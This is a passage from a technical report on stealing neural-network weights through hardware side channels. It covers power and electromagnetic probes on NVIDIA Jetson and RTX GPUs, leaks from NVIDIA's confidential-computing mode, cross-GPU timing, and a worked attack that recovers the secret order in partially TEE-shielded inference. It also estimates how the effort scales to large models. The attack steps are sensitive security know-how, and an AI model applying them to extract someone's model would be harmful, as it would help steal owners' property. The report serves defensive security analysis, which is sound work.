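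The attacker has to know the order in which the GPU adds up the products. NVIDIA's software for running the network is closed-source, so the researchers worked out the order from the compiled code. They then found when each weight leaked by changing one weight at a time on a second, identical board and watching which part of the signal changed.

The victim was EfficientNet, an image-recognition network with millions of parameters, of which the researchers attacked only the first one or two layers.

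| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align traces | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

For the 16-bit weights, the researchers considered only values between −5 and 5, which left 35,330 candidates per weight. Guessing two weights at once would have meant testing about 1.2 billion pairs (own arithmetic), so the attack depends on isolating each weight.

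The 8-bit weights were harder to isolate, because a single GPU instruction can multiply four weights by four inputs and add the results to a running total. The attacker then has to guess four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. Setting three of the inputs to zero leaves only one weight to guess, but the attacker can set the inputs directly only in the first layer. In deeper layers, the attacker would have to find images that produce zeros in the right places. Horvath and colleagues describe ways to do this but leave open whether they work in practice.

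Running more work in parallel on the GPU did little to protect the weights. When the Orin Nano processed 16 inputs at once, it ran 14 times as many threads, yet 500,000 traces were enough to recover each weight, compared with an average of 300,000 for a single input. The researchers expect an attack on a large data-centre GPU to need several probes and cost more, but they did not try one. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

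The experiment made several assumptions in the attacker's favour. The attacker knew the architecture, and the network's weights were random rather than trained. According to Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *BarraCUDA*, the evaluation used the true values of all earlier weights at each step. A real attacker would have only their own earlier guesses, some of them wrong.

### Tensor Cores and an antenna a metre away

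Large models do most of their multiplication on Tensor Cores, the NVIDIA GPU units that multiply small matrices in one instruction. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extended the attack to these units in *Kraken* (2026). They used an infrared camera, which can image through silicon, to locate the Tensor Cores on a Jetson Orin Nano, and placed the probe there.

*Kraken* also made better use of each trace than *BarraCUDA*. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and in this program each group multiplied a weight by 16 different inputs at once. *BarraCUDA* predicted the bit flips of a single thread and treated the other threads as noise, while *Kraken* predicted the total bit flips for all the results that depend on the same weight. A further improvement combines readings from different moments in a trace, since the network uses each weight many times.

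The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of traces per weight as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another. When the researchers combined three readings from each trace, the correct value of one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces. They contrast their result with the "millions" of traces that *BarraCUDA* needed, but *BarraCUDA* reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board. The comparison is not exact, because the newer attack faced a higher clock speed and more parallel work. The attacker again had to be able to set most of the inputs to zero.

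In a separate experiment, the researchers recorded electromagnetic emissions from a distance while the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 ran on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. They left the card intact and tuned a radio receiver to its clock frequency. They could count the model's output tokens from the signal, even without statistical analysis.

To test whether the signal revealed weights, the researchers placed the antenna 100 cm from the chip, behind a pane of glass, and collected two million traces. They targeted the eighth weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer and assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven. This left 5,106 candidates per weight. The correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the last. The signal therefore carries information about the weights, but the attack identified only one of the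 three weights. The researchers say the attack is not yet practical.

Without the seven known weights, the attacker would have to guess their combined contribution as well, which raises the number of possibilities to as many as 2^44 (about 18 trillion). The attacker would also have to keep that contribution constant across traces. A language model's user can't do this, because the input to the first layer always consists of rows from the embedding table.

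Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need all of a model's weights. Many companies adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA might add 65,536 weights to the original 16.8 million (own arithmetic, assuming a rank of 8; the rank determines how many weights LoRA adds). Someone who already has the public model needs only the added weights. This makes fine-tuned models more attractive targets than models trained from scratch, although the researchers have not extracted any LoRA weights.

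### What happens beyond the first layers

Both attacks stop after one or two layers, which leaves open whether an attacker with more time could continue. Qaiss and colleagues tested this in an idealized simulation where the attacker knew the architecture and received the exact number of bit flips at every step, with no noise. Unlike the attacker in *BarraCUDA*, this one had to work with their own recovered weights, including any mistakes. The targets were trained image-recognition networks that used 16-bit floating-point numbers.

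| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | – | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 | Exact key |
| Small network | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 | Copy about as accurate as the original (84.45%) |
| Small network | 8 | About 550,000 | 150,000 | Some weights still wrong |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 | Copy as accurate as the original (92.78%) |
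| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | 200,000 | Failed near the end of the network |

The ResNet-18 attempt took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which the researchers price at more than $5,000. VGG-11 has almost as many weights, so depth appears to matter more than size. Within VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Qaiss and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. The comparison between networks covers only three, but the pattern within VGG-11 also suggests that depth matters.

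### Rounding hides small differences between weights

Floating-point numbers are one reason a network is so much harder to attack than a cipher. A 16-bit floating-point number has about three significant digits, so the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the numbers grow, from about 0.0005 between 0.5 and 1 to about 0.008 between 8 and 16.

Suppose the running total is 8 and the input is 1. A weight of 0.5 makes the new total 8.5. The next possible weight is about 0.5005, which would make the exact total 8.5005, but the processor rounds this to 8.5 as well. In all, 25 different weights give a total of 8.5 (own example and count). The register contains the same bits in every case, so the attacker can't tell these weights apart even with a perfect measurement, and has to wait for inputs that make the totals differ.

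The problem gets worse later in each sum, because the running total tends to grow while the individual products don't. Qaiss and colleagues found that a weight and its most similar neighbour gave the same total about half the time for the second weight in a sum, and almost always for weights late in a long sum. The largest networks they tested add up as many as 4,608 products for each output. Ciphers, by contrast, are designed so that a small change in the key thoroughly changes the result.

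The simulation did not test networks with integer weights, which might be easier to attack because they don't round their sums. This gap is important because companies often convert models to integers to save memory, and *Kraken* and half of *BarraCUDA* attacked networks with 8-bit integer weights.

### Deeper layers give the attacker less to compare

The other difficulty would remain with integers (own inference). Correlation works only if the inputs vary, and a trained network reduces variety by design. An image classifier reduces millions of different pictures to a few categories, and its ReLU activation functions turn many values into zero along the way. If a weight's input is always zero, the weight never affects the total, and no number of traces will reveal it. Omitting that weight does no harm to the copy, at least on similar images.

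Real photographs produced more variety in the deeper layers than the random inputs used in earlier attacks, and so led to fewer mistakes. The researchers also took advantage of the way a convolutional layer slides the same weights across an image. Some positions, such as a corner, may nearly always give zero, so for each weight they chose the position with the most varied inputs. With this method, 20,000 traces were enough to attack VGG-11, whereas the attack failed even with 40,000 when the position was fixed.

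The attacker can also recover a neuron's weights with every sign reversed, because this hardly changes the pattern of bit flips when all the neuron's inputs are zero or positive. The attacker can usually correct the error. In the last layer, a reversed neuron makes the copy fail on one whole category, which the attacker can detect with a few labelled images. In earlier layers, it spoils the correlations in the next layer.

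### Adding realistic noise

In Qaiss and colleagues' simulated attack, even a little noise greatly increased the number of traces needed to copy the eight-layer network. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 bit flips raised the number from 5,000 to about 200,000. A standard deviation of 8 raised it to about 400,000, and at 16 even 800,000 traces were not enough.

To find a realistic noise level, they repeated *BarraCUDA*'s experiment in the simulation and adjusted the noise until the success rate was similar to the original. This required noise with a standard deviation of 850, although a 16-bit register can flip at most 16 bits. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet with 12.24 million traces of real images, this time using the weights they had recovered at each step.

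| Weights recovered exactly | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, earlier weights known | 85.76% | 76.39% |
| Trained network, earlier weights recovered | 33.9% | 1.74% |

In the trained network, this amounts to 293 of 864 weights in the first layer and 5 of 288 in the second (own arithmetic).

Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise only slowly. To bring it from 850 down to 4, an attacker would have to repeat each input about 45,000 times. The eight-layer network requires 200,000 inputs at that noise level, so the attacker would need about nine billion traces, which would take more than 12 years to measure. These totals are this report's own calculations, and they assume independent noise and *BarraCUDA*'s rate of 20 million traces in ten days on one board.

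This estimate may be too pessimistic. The researchers inferred the noise level from a single experiment, and a better probe could lower it. Their simulation also used only one reading of each weight per trace, so it omits the gains *Kraken* made by combining several. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that better measurements and more traces will be enough for a full extraction, and call for new methods. Owners of small models on devices in customers' hands should not rely on that judgment, because the attack has already become faster once.

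### Copies that don't need to be exact

A thief who wants to use a model rarely needs every weight exact. The copy of the eight-layer network still had wrong weights after 150,000 noise-free traces, but the copy made from 5,000 traces already classified images about as well as the original. That copy was also just as useful as the original for designing images that fool the original.

The rounding that hides small differences between weights also often makes small mistakes harmless. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the running total returned to its correct value within a few steps in more than 80% of cases. ReLU removes further errors, since a slightly wrong negative number still becomes zero. Horváth and colleagues had earlier concluded from simulations that errors would spread from layer to layer and make extraction inefficient, but they treated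 the errors as random noise on the weights, which doesn't account for how often rounding cancels them.

An attacker can also benefit from recovering only some of the layers. At a layer the attack can't recover, the best guess for a weight no longer stands out from the others, so the attacker knows where to stop. They can keep the layers recovered so far, fill the rest with random weights and train the network on their own images. In all three networks, keeping more of the original layers substantially reduced the number of labelled images needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The early layers are the easiest to recover, so this could be a more realistic use of the channel than copying a whole model, but the researchers tested it only with layers recovered from noise-free traces.

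An attacker can also use the probe to learn whether a ReLU neuron's total is positive or negative, which is much simpler than recovering the value of a weight. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) does this using electromagnetic emissions. As in the attack by Spielman and colleagues on activation functions, the inputs at which a neuron's total changes sign yield equations for its weights. The method splits the network at its ReLU activation functions and solves the parts separately.

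It produced a copy of a network with 1.7 million parameters that gave the same answer as the original for 93.2% of inputs. A copy of a shortened version of MobileNet, an image-recognition network for small devices, matched the original for 88.4%. Both were copies of complete networks, not just first layers, but the originals ran on a microcontroller, a simple chip that does far less at once than a GPU, so the attacker faced much less noise.

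## What leaks when the model runs on a GPU

Recovering weights with a probe requires physical access to the chip. A host without that access can still observe traffic between the GPU and the main processor, because in current systems the traffic passes through memory that the host can read. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the contents of this traffic, so the host sees mostly the sizes and times of transfers. These could help it recover the model's architecture but don't directly reveal the values of the weights.

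### The path of a request

The GPU in confidential mode cannot read the private memory of the confidential virtual machine, and a hardware firewall keeps the host out of the protected part of the GPU's memory. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes how data get across. The sender encrypts them and puts them in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary shared memory, and the receiver copies and decrypts them. A request to a language model then takes this route:

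1. The confidential virtual machine splits the prompt into tokens, encrypts the token numbers and puts them in the buffer.
2. The GPU copies the numbers into its protected memory and decrypts them.
3. The virtual machine sends encrypted commands that start kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. The kernels calculate the model's layers with unencrypted weights.
4. The GPU encrypts the result and puts it in the buffer.
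5. The virtual machine decrypts the result, turns it into text and sends it to the user over an encrypted connection.

The third and fourth steps repeat for every token of the answer. The table also includes loading the model, which happens once. Except for tokenization, its entries are inferred from the design.

| Step | What the host can still observe | Outcome it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the weights | Size and timing of the encrypted copies | Architecture recovery |
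| Tokenizing the prompt | Memory accesses that reveal the text | Functional copy, by supplying prompts for distillation |
| Sending the input | Size of the copy, and so the prompt's length | None directly |
| Starting kernels | Number and timing of the commands | Architecture recovery |
| Calculating on the GPU | Duration and overall power draw | Rough architecture recovery; exact weights only with a physical probe, if at all |
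| Returning each token | Number, size and spacing of the copies | Rough architecture recovery |

### What sizes and times could reveal

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) states that AES-GCM encrypts copies between processor and GPU. It hides the contents of a message but leaves its length almost unchanged, so if a program copies each weight matrix separately, the host can list the matrix sizes. A copy of about 117 megabytes would fit a matrix of 14,336 by 4,096 two-byte weights, as in LLaMA-3 8B, but also one of 8,192 by 7,168 (own arithmetic). The host would need other clues, such as the sizes of neighbouring matrices, to tell them apart. Loading everything in equal blocks would hide the individual sizes but not the total, which the host already knows from the encrypted files.

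The amount of data the GPU returns can reveal the size of the model's vocabulary. If the virtual machine chooses the next token, the GPU has to return a score for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama 3.2, with 128,256 tokens and four bytes per score, that is about 513 kilobytes each time (own arithmetic). If the GPU chooses the token, it returns only the token's ID, which takes perhaps four bytes.

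The time between tokens gives an upper bound on how many weights the model uses for each one, because the GPU has to read every weight it needs at least once per token. At an assumed three terabytes per second, it can read 18 gigabytes in six milliseconds. If the model's files total 60 gigabytes and a token arrives every six milliseconds, the model probably uses less than a third of its weights for each token, which would suggest a mixture of experts. This estimate is the report's own arithmetic for one GPU, and it fails if the service drafts several tokens at once.

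The commands sent to the GPU give a third clue about the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that every kernel submission crosses an encrypted control channel. A language model repeats nearly the same layer dozens of times, so I infer that a host that could see each submission might count the layers from the repetitions. Software that bundles many kernels into one submission would make the layers harder to count.

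The ciphertext side channel does not help the host here. The GPU's copy engines, which encrypt and move the data, advance a counter after every message, so the same value produces a different ciphertext each time.

### What an independent analysis found

NVIDIA has published little about how its confidential mode works internally. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it on H100 GPUs attached to AMD processors. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to log what the drivers sent, and looked at the shared memory as a host would.

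Researchers found that the driver encrypts the commands it exchanges with the GPU's control processor but leaves their metadata readable, including the position of the next message in the queue and the number of blocks the message fills. When a command filled more than one block, they could infer its type "with high accuracy". The host can find the queue by scanning memory for a page whose first entry is the page's own address. An attacker can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

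A second leak came from the timing of small memory transfers through the control processor. Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 of them over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 8 to 256 bytes, so a transfer's duration reveals something about its size. These transfers cannot have carried a large model. Even if every one had been 4,096 bytes, they would have totaled 18 megabytes, while an 8-billion-parameter model has 16 gigabytes of weights (own arithmetic, at two bytes per weight).

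The host can also see the commands that erase freed GPU memory, because the driver signs but does not encrypt them. Since the driver erases large areas in smaller chunks, the host might be able to work out how much memory a program has released (my inference). The researchers did not recover a model's architecture or weights from any of these leaks, but they did not try to.

The weights, which the model's owner has most reason to protect, travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. CUDA's main components are closed-source, so outsiders have been able to check this path the least, and Gu and colleagues rate its security as unknown. They saw CUDA fetch encryption keys for the copy engines, which fits NVIDIA's description, but they call the rest of their account "reasoned speculation".

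The researchers also scanned the GPU's 16 megabytes of control registers. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, but that still leaves 1,042 readable fields, most of which NVIDIA has not documented. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the bookkeeping and making transfer timing uniform.

### The key is a smaller target than the weights

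While the model loads, its encrypted weights are in memory that the host can copy, and the keys that encrypt them are in the confidential virtual machine. An attacker who saved the encrypted weights and later extracted the keys could recover the exact weights, however large the model is. On an H100, up to eight keys protect the data that CUDA programs copy to the GPU, one for each copy engine. This attack is an inference, and Gu and colleagues do not report attempting it. It is plausible because bus interposers have already been used to extract signing keys from confidential virtual machines.

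Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine gets the model without attacking the GPU, because the virtual machine decrypts the weights before sending them to the GPU. An attacker who forges the main processor's attestation can also get the model this way. Gu and colleagues also note that published attacks on GPU caches and on GPUs divided between customers usually require the attacker to run code on the same GPU as the victim. In confidential mode, an attacker would usually have to break into the virtual machine first.

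The shared buffer would be unnecessary if the GPU could access the virtual machine's private memory directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a standard that allows this over an encrypted link, provided that the processor, the GPU and any switch between them support it. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's version 590 driver still uses the buffer on both Hopper and Blackwell, while Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in February 2026. Someone with instruments on the link could presumably still measure when data passes and how much.

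### Unencrypted weights in GPU memory

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that its Blackwell successor, the B100, encrypts it. *CloakLM* (2026) states that weights are stored in memory as plain text on both generations, protected only by access control, because encrypting every access would slow the GPU too much. The 2025 claim about the B100 was untested because no cloud company then offered B100s in confidential mode. An owner should assume that the memory is unencrypted unless NVIDIA documents otherwise.

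An attacker who could read the GPU's memory would get the exact weights at once, but that memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it, and judge that such an attempt would probably destroy the chip. The threat model also excludes denial of service. It includes a host that controls the firmware, records the traffic to the GPU or moves the GPU to another virtual machine.

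The largest models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On Hopper these exchanges are unencrypted for performance reasons, according to an NVIDIA presentation cited by Gu and colleagues. *CloakLM*, however, describes them as encrypted. Blackwell encrypts them. Weights normally stay on their own GPU, but intermediate results are sensitive too, because someone who recorded enough inputs and outputs of one matrix multiplication could solve for its weights with ordinary algebra. In practice the traffic often combines the effects of several operations, which makes the equations much harder to solve (own inference).

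Confidential mode turns off measuring features, including all GPU performance counters, NVIDIA engineers wrote in ACM Queue in 2023. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on, but the attestation report shows when that mode is active, so a key management service can refuse to release a model to that GPU. Disabling the counters does not hide the size and timing of transfers or stop the host from metering the server's power supply. Gu and colleagues did not test power metering.

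Four searches made for this report, two of research preprints and two of the web, found no published extraction of a model's weights or architecture from a GPU in confidential mode. This is weak evidence that no such attack exists, because none of the searches used terms specific to weight extraction or looked for leaks on Blackwell in particular. In *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) concluded that the risks of extending TEEs to GPUs "remain uncertain".

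### Timing from a neighbouring GPU

Another customer on the same server can't observe the transfers as the host can, but may still be able to time them. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) treated two GPUs in one machine as if they were rented to an attacker and a victim. The attacker's GPU repeatedly read its own data from main memory and timed each read. When the victim's GPU wrote to main memory, the two GPUs competed for the same memory controller and the attacker's reads took longer.

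The attacker could tell how long the model had spent writing its answer from how long the slowdown lasted. Across five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the attacker's estimates of answer length had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. In some cases the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request, because refusals were shorter. About a third of the runs failed because the attacker could not separate one request from the next.

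The models that leaked kept part of their data in main memory and so wrote to it continuously. A 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used serving program, leaked nothing measurable in four configurations, even when the researchers tried to provoke a leak. Its transfers came in short bursts, and Song and colleagues say a detectable signal requires an average of at least about two gigabytes per second.

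Their setup does not include confidential mode. The slowdown depended on how many different memory pages the victim wrote to, so a confidential GPU that reused a small bounce buffer might leak less (own inference). Leaked answer lengths affect users' privacy but do not help an attacker steal the weights.

### Keeping only part of the model in a TEE

Some designs avoid the need for a confidential GPU by keeping a small part of the work in a TEE on the main processor and sending the rest, in obfuscated form, to an ordinary GPU that the host controls. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026), these designs are appealing because many TEEs lack the memory or computing power for a large model, and confidential GPUs are not available everywhere, least of all on customers' own devices.

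In TransLinkGuard, one such design, the owner locks the model by shuffling the rows of its weight matrices in a secret order. The GPU gets the shuffled matrices. It can produce correct results only if the numbers it multiplies by them are in the same order, and only the TEE knows that order. The host could discover it by comparing the numbers that enter the TEE with those that come out, so the TEE disguises them:

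1. **Mask.** The TEE adds a secret random number to each input and then shuffles the list.
2. **Offload.** The GPU multiplies the masked list by the locked weights.
3. **Restore.** The TEE subtracts what the mask contributed to the result.

Leaving out the shuffle, suppose a layer turns two inputs a and b into the outputs 3a and 2b − a (own example). Adding the masks 5 and 3 to the true inputs 1 and 2 gives 6 and 5, which the GPU turns into 18 and 4. The layer would turn the masks alone into 15 and 1. Subtracting these from the GPU's results leaves 3 and 3, the correct outputs for 1 and 2. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so that a masked value looks completely random.

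The last step is difficult because the TEE has to multiply the mask by the same large matrix to find what the mask contributed, which is the work it was meant to avoid. For LLaMA-3 8B, Saini and colleagues measured more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token. One shortcut is to prepare a few masks and their contributions in advance, then mix them in new random proportions each time. With ten prepared masks, the calculation takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

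### How reused masks give away the order

Each mask for LLaMA-3 8B is a list of 14,336 numbers, but mixtures of the same ten masks are not random enough. They all follow the same hidden pattern, which the host can learn from the messages it receives.

The attack can be worked by hand for a list of four numbers and a single prepared mask (own example). The host controls the GPU, so it can choose what to send to the TEE. It first sends four zeros and gets back only the shuffled mask, say 4, 2, 6, 2. Because there is only one prepared mask, every later mask must be a multiple of 2, 1, 3, 1. The host then sends 1, 0, 0, 0 and gets back 10, 5, 16, 5. The first, second and fourth numbers are five times the pattern, but the third is 16 instead of 15, which shows that the TEE moves the first number to third place. Repeating this for the other places reveals the whole order.

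With ten prepared masks, the host needs about ten queries of zeros to learn the pattern, and then one query for each place in the list. The GPU already holds all the weights, only in the wrong order, so the order is all the attacker needs for exact weight recovery. Having unlocked one layer, the attacker goes on to the next. Saini and colleagues report these times for a single layer:

| Model | Length of the list | Queries | Minutes per layer |
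|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At this rate, all 32 layers of the smallest model would take about three hours and 20 minutes (own arithmetic). The program used only one processor thread, so an attacker who used more could be faster. The rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B got the same score as the original on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

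Adding masks delays the attack but doesn't prevent it, because the attack time grows only in proportion to the number of masks. A TEE with 128 megabytes of memory has room for at most 56 masks per layer for LLaMA-3 8B. When a random selection of the masks was used each time, the host needed more queries but still recovered the full pattern.

The researchers ran the attack on their own simulation of a design like TransLinkGuard. They argue that TransLinkGuard would need prepared masks to work at the scale of a language model, but they don't show that it uses them. The evidence is firmer for Soter, which is known to reuse ten prepared test inputs to check whether the GPU has tampered with a calculation. Saini and colleagues found the shared pattern in those tests too, so an attacker could answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

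### Why this favours full isolation

The attack on reused masks exploits a flaw in the cryptographic design and uses no side channel. Saini and colleagues assume a TEE that leaks nothing, and the host reads only the messages that the protocol deliberately sends it. Constant-time code, encrypted memory and protection against single-stepping would therefore not prevent the attack. The remedy is to use each mask only once, but if the TEE stored 56 single-use masks per layer, they would last for only 56 tokens (own arithmetic). Calculating new ones takes the two seconds per token that the shortcut was meant to save.

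Partial shielding has another weakness when the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. Earlier attacks cited by Saini and colleagues statistically matched the disguised weights against the public originals. Both kinds of attack are possible because the host has access to the disguised weights and to each layer's inputs and outputs.

A GPU in confidential mode gives the host neither. The model's owner has to trust NVIDIA's largely closed design and accept that sizes and times remain visible, but a host that knows only those still has to find the weights. For a large model, full isolation is the better choice wherever the hardware supports it. On phones and other devices without a confidential GPU, an owner considering partial shielding should first check whether the system ever reuses a mask.

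## How the effort grows with the size of the model

*BarraCUDA* recovered 9,564 weights from a small GPU. A model with 70 billion weights has about seven million times as many (own arithmetic). Adnan Siraj Rakin, who researches model security at Binghamton University, writes in Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can "scalably and predictably" recover parameters at the size of a language model. Estimating how far out of reach that is requires extrapolating from the small experiments, and different parts of the work scale differently.

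### Where the effort goes

| Part of the work | What it involves | How it grows with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Control of the host and, for physical channels, time with the hardware | Hardly at all |
| Preparation | Fitting the attack to one processor and one software version | With the variety of layers, not their size |
| Measurement | Running the model and recording traces | With the number of weights or layers, depending on the attack |
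| Analysis | Turning traces into weights | With the number of weights times the number of traces |
| Risk of detection | The chance that someone notices and stops the attack | With the time that measurement takes |

Preparation is mostly skilled labour. *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2026) explains that public attack code works only on the processor and victim program it was written for. On another processor, the attacker has to recalibrate the timing thresholds and delays, and sometimes restructure the attack. For example, the threshold that separates a fast memory read from a slow one was nearly ten times smaller on an Arm processor than on an x86 processor, the type that Intel and AMD make. But once the preparation is finished, it can be reused against every victim with the same hardware and software, whatever the size of the model.

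The longer an attack runs, the more likely it is to be detected. If the chance of detection is 1% a day, the cumulative chance is about 10% after ten days, 63% after 100 days and 97% after a year (own example). The daily risk is probably higher for an attack that floods the service with unusual queries than for a probe that a dishonest hosting company attaches to its own server.

### Twenty queries for each weight

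Spielman and colleagues give a formula for their attack on activation functions:

Q = P × N × S

Q is the number of queries, P the number of unknown parameters in each neuron, N the number of neurons and S the number of steps in each search. P × N is the total number of parameters, so with 20 steps the attack needs 20 queries per parameter, or 1.4 trillion for 70 billion weights. At 1,000 queries a second, they would take about 44 years (own arithmetic, like the other figures in this subsection). This assumes that the attack works on every layer, although it worked fully only on the first. A rate of 1,000 queries a second is also generous, since the log of the original attack shows about 1.5 runs a second on a tiny network. At that pace, the queries would take about 29,000 years.

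The first weakness of this estimate is that the queries can run in parallel. A hosting company that runs the same model on 1,000 machines could divide the work among them and finish in 16 days.

A better algorithm might save far more. Every run of the network reveals the instruction count of every neuron in the layer, but Spielman and colleagues search for only one neuron's parameters at a time. They note that calibration could cover a whole layer at once but do not extend the idea to the search. Suppose an attacker did, and the 70 billion weights formed 80 layers with 8,192 inputs each. The attack would then need 20 queries for each of a neuron's 8,193 parameters in each layer, or about 13 million in all. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take less than four hours. A real search would need more queries, because an input that brings one neuron close to a boundary gives the attacker less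 information about the others. Even 100 times as many would take about 15 days.

The 44-year figure applies to one algorithm, so a model's owner shouldn't treat it as a safety margin. Zhao and colleagues note that current theory cannot quantify the fundamental limits of model extraction, which leaves the minimum effort unknown.

The attack also requires activation functions that branch and inputs that the attacker can choose freely. These requirements protect a large model better than the number of queries does. Many matrices in a language model also feed straight into another multiplication, so no activation function reveals their totals (own inference).

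Aiming for a functional copy instead of an exact one saves little effort in this attack, because the early steps of each search only narrow down a very wide range of possible values. After 15 steps the average error was still 0.27, which is large when most weights probably lie between −1 and 1.

By the same formula, a small network with 100,000 parameters in vulnerable layers would take only two million queries, or about 15 days at the measured pace.

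### Traces and depth

In power analysis, the number of traces needed depends more on the model's depth than on its number of weights. In the noise-free simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, a functional copy took 5,000 traces for eight layers and 20,000 for 11, and even 200,000 were not enough for 21 layers. If this growth is exponential, each extra layer multiplies the number of traces by the same factor, which can be estimated from the results in at least three ways. The table applies each estimate to the 89 layers between VGG-11 and a 100-layer model (own arithmetic).

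| Basis for the estimate | Factor per layer | Traces for 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| From 11 to 21 layers | More than 1.26 | More than 1.6 × 10^13 |
| From 8 to 11 layers | 1.59 | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| From the second to the fifth layer of VGG-11 | 2.15 | 9 × 10^33 |

These totals span 20 powers of ten, so none is worth much as a forecast, but all of them imply that extra equipment would achieve little. Starting from 11 layers, an attacker with 1,000 times as many probes and boards could add about 15 layers at the middle rate and at most 30 at the lowest, which would still leave the total far short of 100. At *BarraCUDA*'s pace of two million traces a day, collecting even the lowest total would take one board about 22,000 years and 1,000 boards about 22 years. All these figures leave out noise, which in the simulation could raise the number of traces a hundredfold.

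The number of weights has more effect on the analysis. The attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 GPU-hours for 11 million weights and 200,000 traces, and eight GPUs rent for $17.27 an hour. At the same rate per weight, 70 billion weights would take 15 million GPU-hours and cost about $33 million. If the cost also rises in proportion to the number of traces, it would be about $2,600 trillion for the lowest total in the table (own arithmetic).

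To extract large models, an attacker would need a method that lowers the growth rate. At the middle rate, a method that needs a tenth of the traces would let the attacker extract a model only five layers deeper with the same number of traces. Settling for a functional copy wouldn't reduce the effort either, because the 5,000 and 20,000 traces already produced only functional copies.

The growth rate may also be lower for language models to begin with. Qaiss and colleagues tested only image classifiers with ten categories. A language model chooses among 100,000 tokens or more, so its deeper layers may vary more and give the attacker more to compare (own inference). On the other hand, "100 layers" understates the depth. The researchers mention GPT-3, with 96 Transformer layers, and PaLM, with 118, and each Transformer layer contains several matrix multiplications in a row. They consider their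 techniques unlikely to scale to such models. I trust that judgement more than any of the totals above.

None of this protects a shallow network on a customer's device. At eight layers, an attacker would need few traces if the measurements had no noise, so noise is the main obstacle.

Rakin suggests that attackers could aim for less, recovering only coarse facts about the weights, such as their signs or which ones are zero, and using them to give ordinary training a better start. This avoids the need to collect as many traces as the attacks above, but the attacker has to pay for training, and nobody knows how much these facts would reduce that cost for a large language model.

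### A key is billions of times smaller

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 1.12 trillion bits, about 4.4 billion times as many as a typical 256-bit signing key. The table shows how long each secret would take to pass through a channel that carries one bit per second (own arithmetic).

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at one bit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Signing or encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes |
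| Decision tree with 100 thresholds, 32 bits each | 3,200 | 53 minutes |
| First layer of the insurance network, 32 bits per parameter | 38,400 | 11 hours |
| VGG-11, 16 bits per weight | 155 million | 5 years |
| Language model with 70 billion weights, 16 bits each | 1.12 trillion | 35,000 years |

A side channel that is far too slow to extract a model's weights can still leak a key that gives access to them. An attacker who steals an attestation key can use it to obtain the decryption key fraudulently, then copy the encrypted model files by ordinary means. Copying 70 billion weights at one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes.

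A decryption key is also easier to check than a model's weights. An attacker who has all but 20 bits of the key can try the remaining million or so possibilities and see which one produces a readable file. A wrong weight causes no such obvious failure, although the model may work well enough with it.

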